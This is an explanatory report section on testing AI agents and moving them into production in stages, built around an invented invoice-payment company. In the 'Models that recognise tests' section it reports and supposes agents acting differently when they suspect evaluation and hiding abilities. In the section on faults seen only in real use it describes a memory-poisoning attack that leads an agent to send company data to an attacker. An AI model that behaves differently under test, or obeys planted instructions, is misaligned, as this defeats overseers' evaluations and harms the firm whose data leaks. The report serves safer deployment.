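An ordinary company is unlikely to get much protection from the exemption. Letting an agent rank real job applicants is testing in real-world conditions, even if the company calls it a pilot, and data protection law still applies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that even academic researchers may be liable under the Act if they publish their software alongside their papers. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system must comply once research has turned it into a product.

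### Models that recognise tests

Experiments are less useful if an agent behaves differently when tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

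A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% does not measure how misleading the results were. These tests also often use unusual situations, while a batch of old invoices may look more like ordinary work. But if an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, 300 clean runs are weak evidence of how it will handle real payments. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may hide its abilities.

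The invented company can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, amounts and email threads. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in testing with its behaviour after launch. If the agent checked every supplier's record in testing but skips 3% of them after launch, either the invoices have changed or the test was misleading. This is a reason to watch the agent closely after launch and to doubt any approval based only on laboratory tests.

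### Faults that appear only in real use

Some faults will not appear in an isolated environment, however long the experiment lasts. Summer Yue's agent followed her instructions in a small test inbox but lost them in her much larger real inbox. Replacing names in old invoices can also remove details that cause faults, such as two suppliers with almost identical names.

Attacks that develop slowly are another example. IMDA describes how an attacker could plant two harmless-looking instructions in an agent's memory at different times. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The second is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Nothing happens until the agent prepares its next report, when it sends the company's data to the attacker. An eight-week test with a fresh memory could easily miss this.

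Isolated research therefore has to be followed by limited real use, during which the company is still collecting evidence and the people affected are part of the experiment. The European Union defines informed consent for real-world tests as agreement that people give freely after learning everything relevant to their decision. Even where the law does not require consent, the company could tell a few suppliers about the trial, let them opt out and give them a clerk's phone number.

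### The cost of waiting

Waiting to put an agent system into production means losing whatever it would have saved in the meantime. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

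No direct comparison supports that estimate, but even if the true saving was half as large, refusing to use agents would have meant giving up a large saving. The example is a weaker argument for putting untested agents into production, because a company can test a program written by agents before anyone depends on it, whereas an agent that pays suppliers affects them straight away.

Users of agents also see drawbacks to going without them. Pan and colleagues found that 83% of practitioners who had compared an agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent. Some interviewed teams said their agents were ten times faster than people, which helped where staff were short. But these respondents already had agents in use or in a pilot, so the survey would have missed most teams that tried agents and gave up.

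Matching invoices by hand costs about $33,000 a month, so delaying the invoice agent by three months would cost up to $100,000 in lost savings. The delay would be worthwhile if it removed, for instance, a 10% chance of losing more than $1 million, but not if the only danger were a few wrong matches costing $600 each.

The company can start using the agent for matching fairly soon, because matching brings most of the savings and mistakes there cost little and are easy to correct. It can keep the agent away from bank details for much longer. The 50 monthly changes of bank details carry most of the danger, and they take a clerk only 12.5 hours, so leaving them to the clerk costs little.

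### Moving to production in stages

Pan and colleagues found that in 2025 developers tended to release agents inside their own organisation first, where errors mattered less and people were more available to supervise. About 52% of the deployed agents mainly served employees, and 40% served outside customers. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but starting with internal users is still sensible.

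After the isolated experiment, the invoice agent could go through these stages:

1. **Running beside the old process.** The agent receives every real invoice, but the payment system ignores its output. Clerks do the work as before without seeing the agent's answers.
2. **Limited release.** The agent handles invoices from 20 long-standing suppliers, with a limit of $500 a payment and ten payments a day. A clerk approves each payment at first and later reviews them afterwards.
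3. **Wider release with sampling.** The agent handles most invoices, and an auditor checks a sample.

Running the agent beside the clerks also shows how well the clerks do. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 10,000 matches, and a supervisor finds that the agent was wrong 12 times and the clerks 48 times. The agent would be the better matcher. Checking only the disagreements would miss matches that both got wrong in the same way, so a few cases of agreement need checking too. This stage cannot show how outsiders react to the agent, because the agent sends no emails and makes no payments.

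Under the second stage's limits, the company would lose at most $25,000 in a five-day week, even if every payment went to the wrong account.

Utah is using similar stages in medicine. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

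| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot starts with a low-risk treatment and increases the AI's autonomy in steps that outsiders can understand. But its patient numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious problem with a prescription, the chance of seeing a case would be only about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. The first stage also depends on physicians reading each case properly.

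A company that copies this design should base promotion on results as well as on volume. For the invoice agent, matching could move to the next stage after 3,000 invoices with no more than five wrong matches and no payment to an unconfirmed account. IMDA's advice to set pass and fail criteria beforehand is especially useful here, because a team that has spent months on an agent will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

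### What should send a system back

Approval for production applies to a particular system doing a particular job. The EU AI Act has a related concept for high-risk systems, called a "substantial modification". It means a change that the provider's first assessment did not plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company can use a similar test for any agent, and match the response to what has changed:

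| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Repeats the isolated tests on stored cases, then runs the agent beside the clerks for a week |
| A new tool or permission | Reassesses the risk and repeats the isolated tests |
| A new kind of work, such as invoices in another language | Runs the agent beside the clerks for those invoices only |
| More wrong matches than the limit allows | Has a clerk approve every match until someone finds the cause |
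| A successful deception or unexplained behaviour | Stops the agent, rebuilds it from a clean copy and returns it to isolation |

Switching to a better model can make a workflow worse. Pan and colleagues found that instructions and surrounding software often come to depend on how one particular model behaves. One team had to keep older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its workflow. A contract or setting that fixes the model version lets the company choose when to change it.

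The pace of change makes this harder. METR (November 2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tracks models' "time horizon" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR estimates it doubles about every 3.6 months.

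At that rate, the time horizon would roughly triple during a six-month experiment, so the results could describe a model that the company no longer wants to use. Short experiments are therefore better, and if the team keeps the test cases, it can repeat the experiments on the next model in days.

A long time horizon does not justify skipping the tests, because it measures the length of tasks that the model fails half the time, and METR's tasks are mostly software. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Real failures are less regular, but the calculation shows that the tasks a model can do reliably enough for a payment system are much shorter than its time horizon.

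The company can send an agent back to research only if it still has enough trained clerks to handle urgent invoices for as long as it takes to repeat the tests. Otherwise, managers will be under pressure to keep a faulty agent running.
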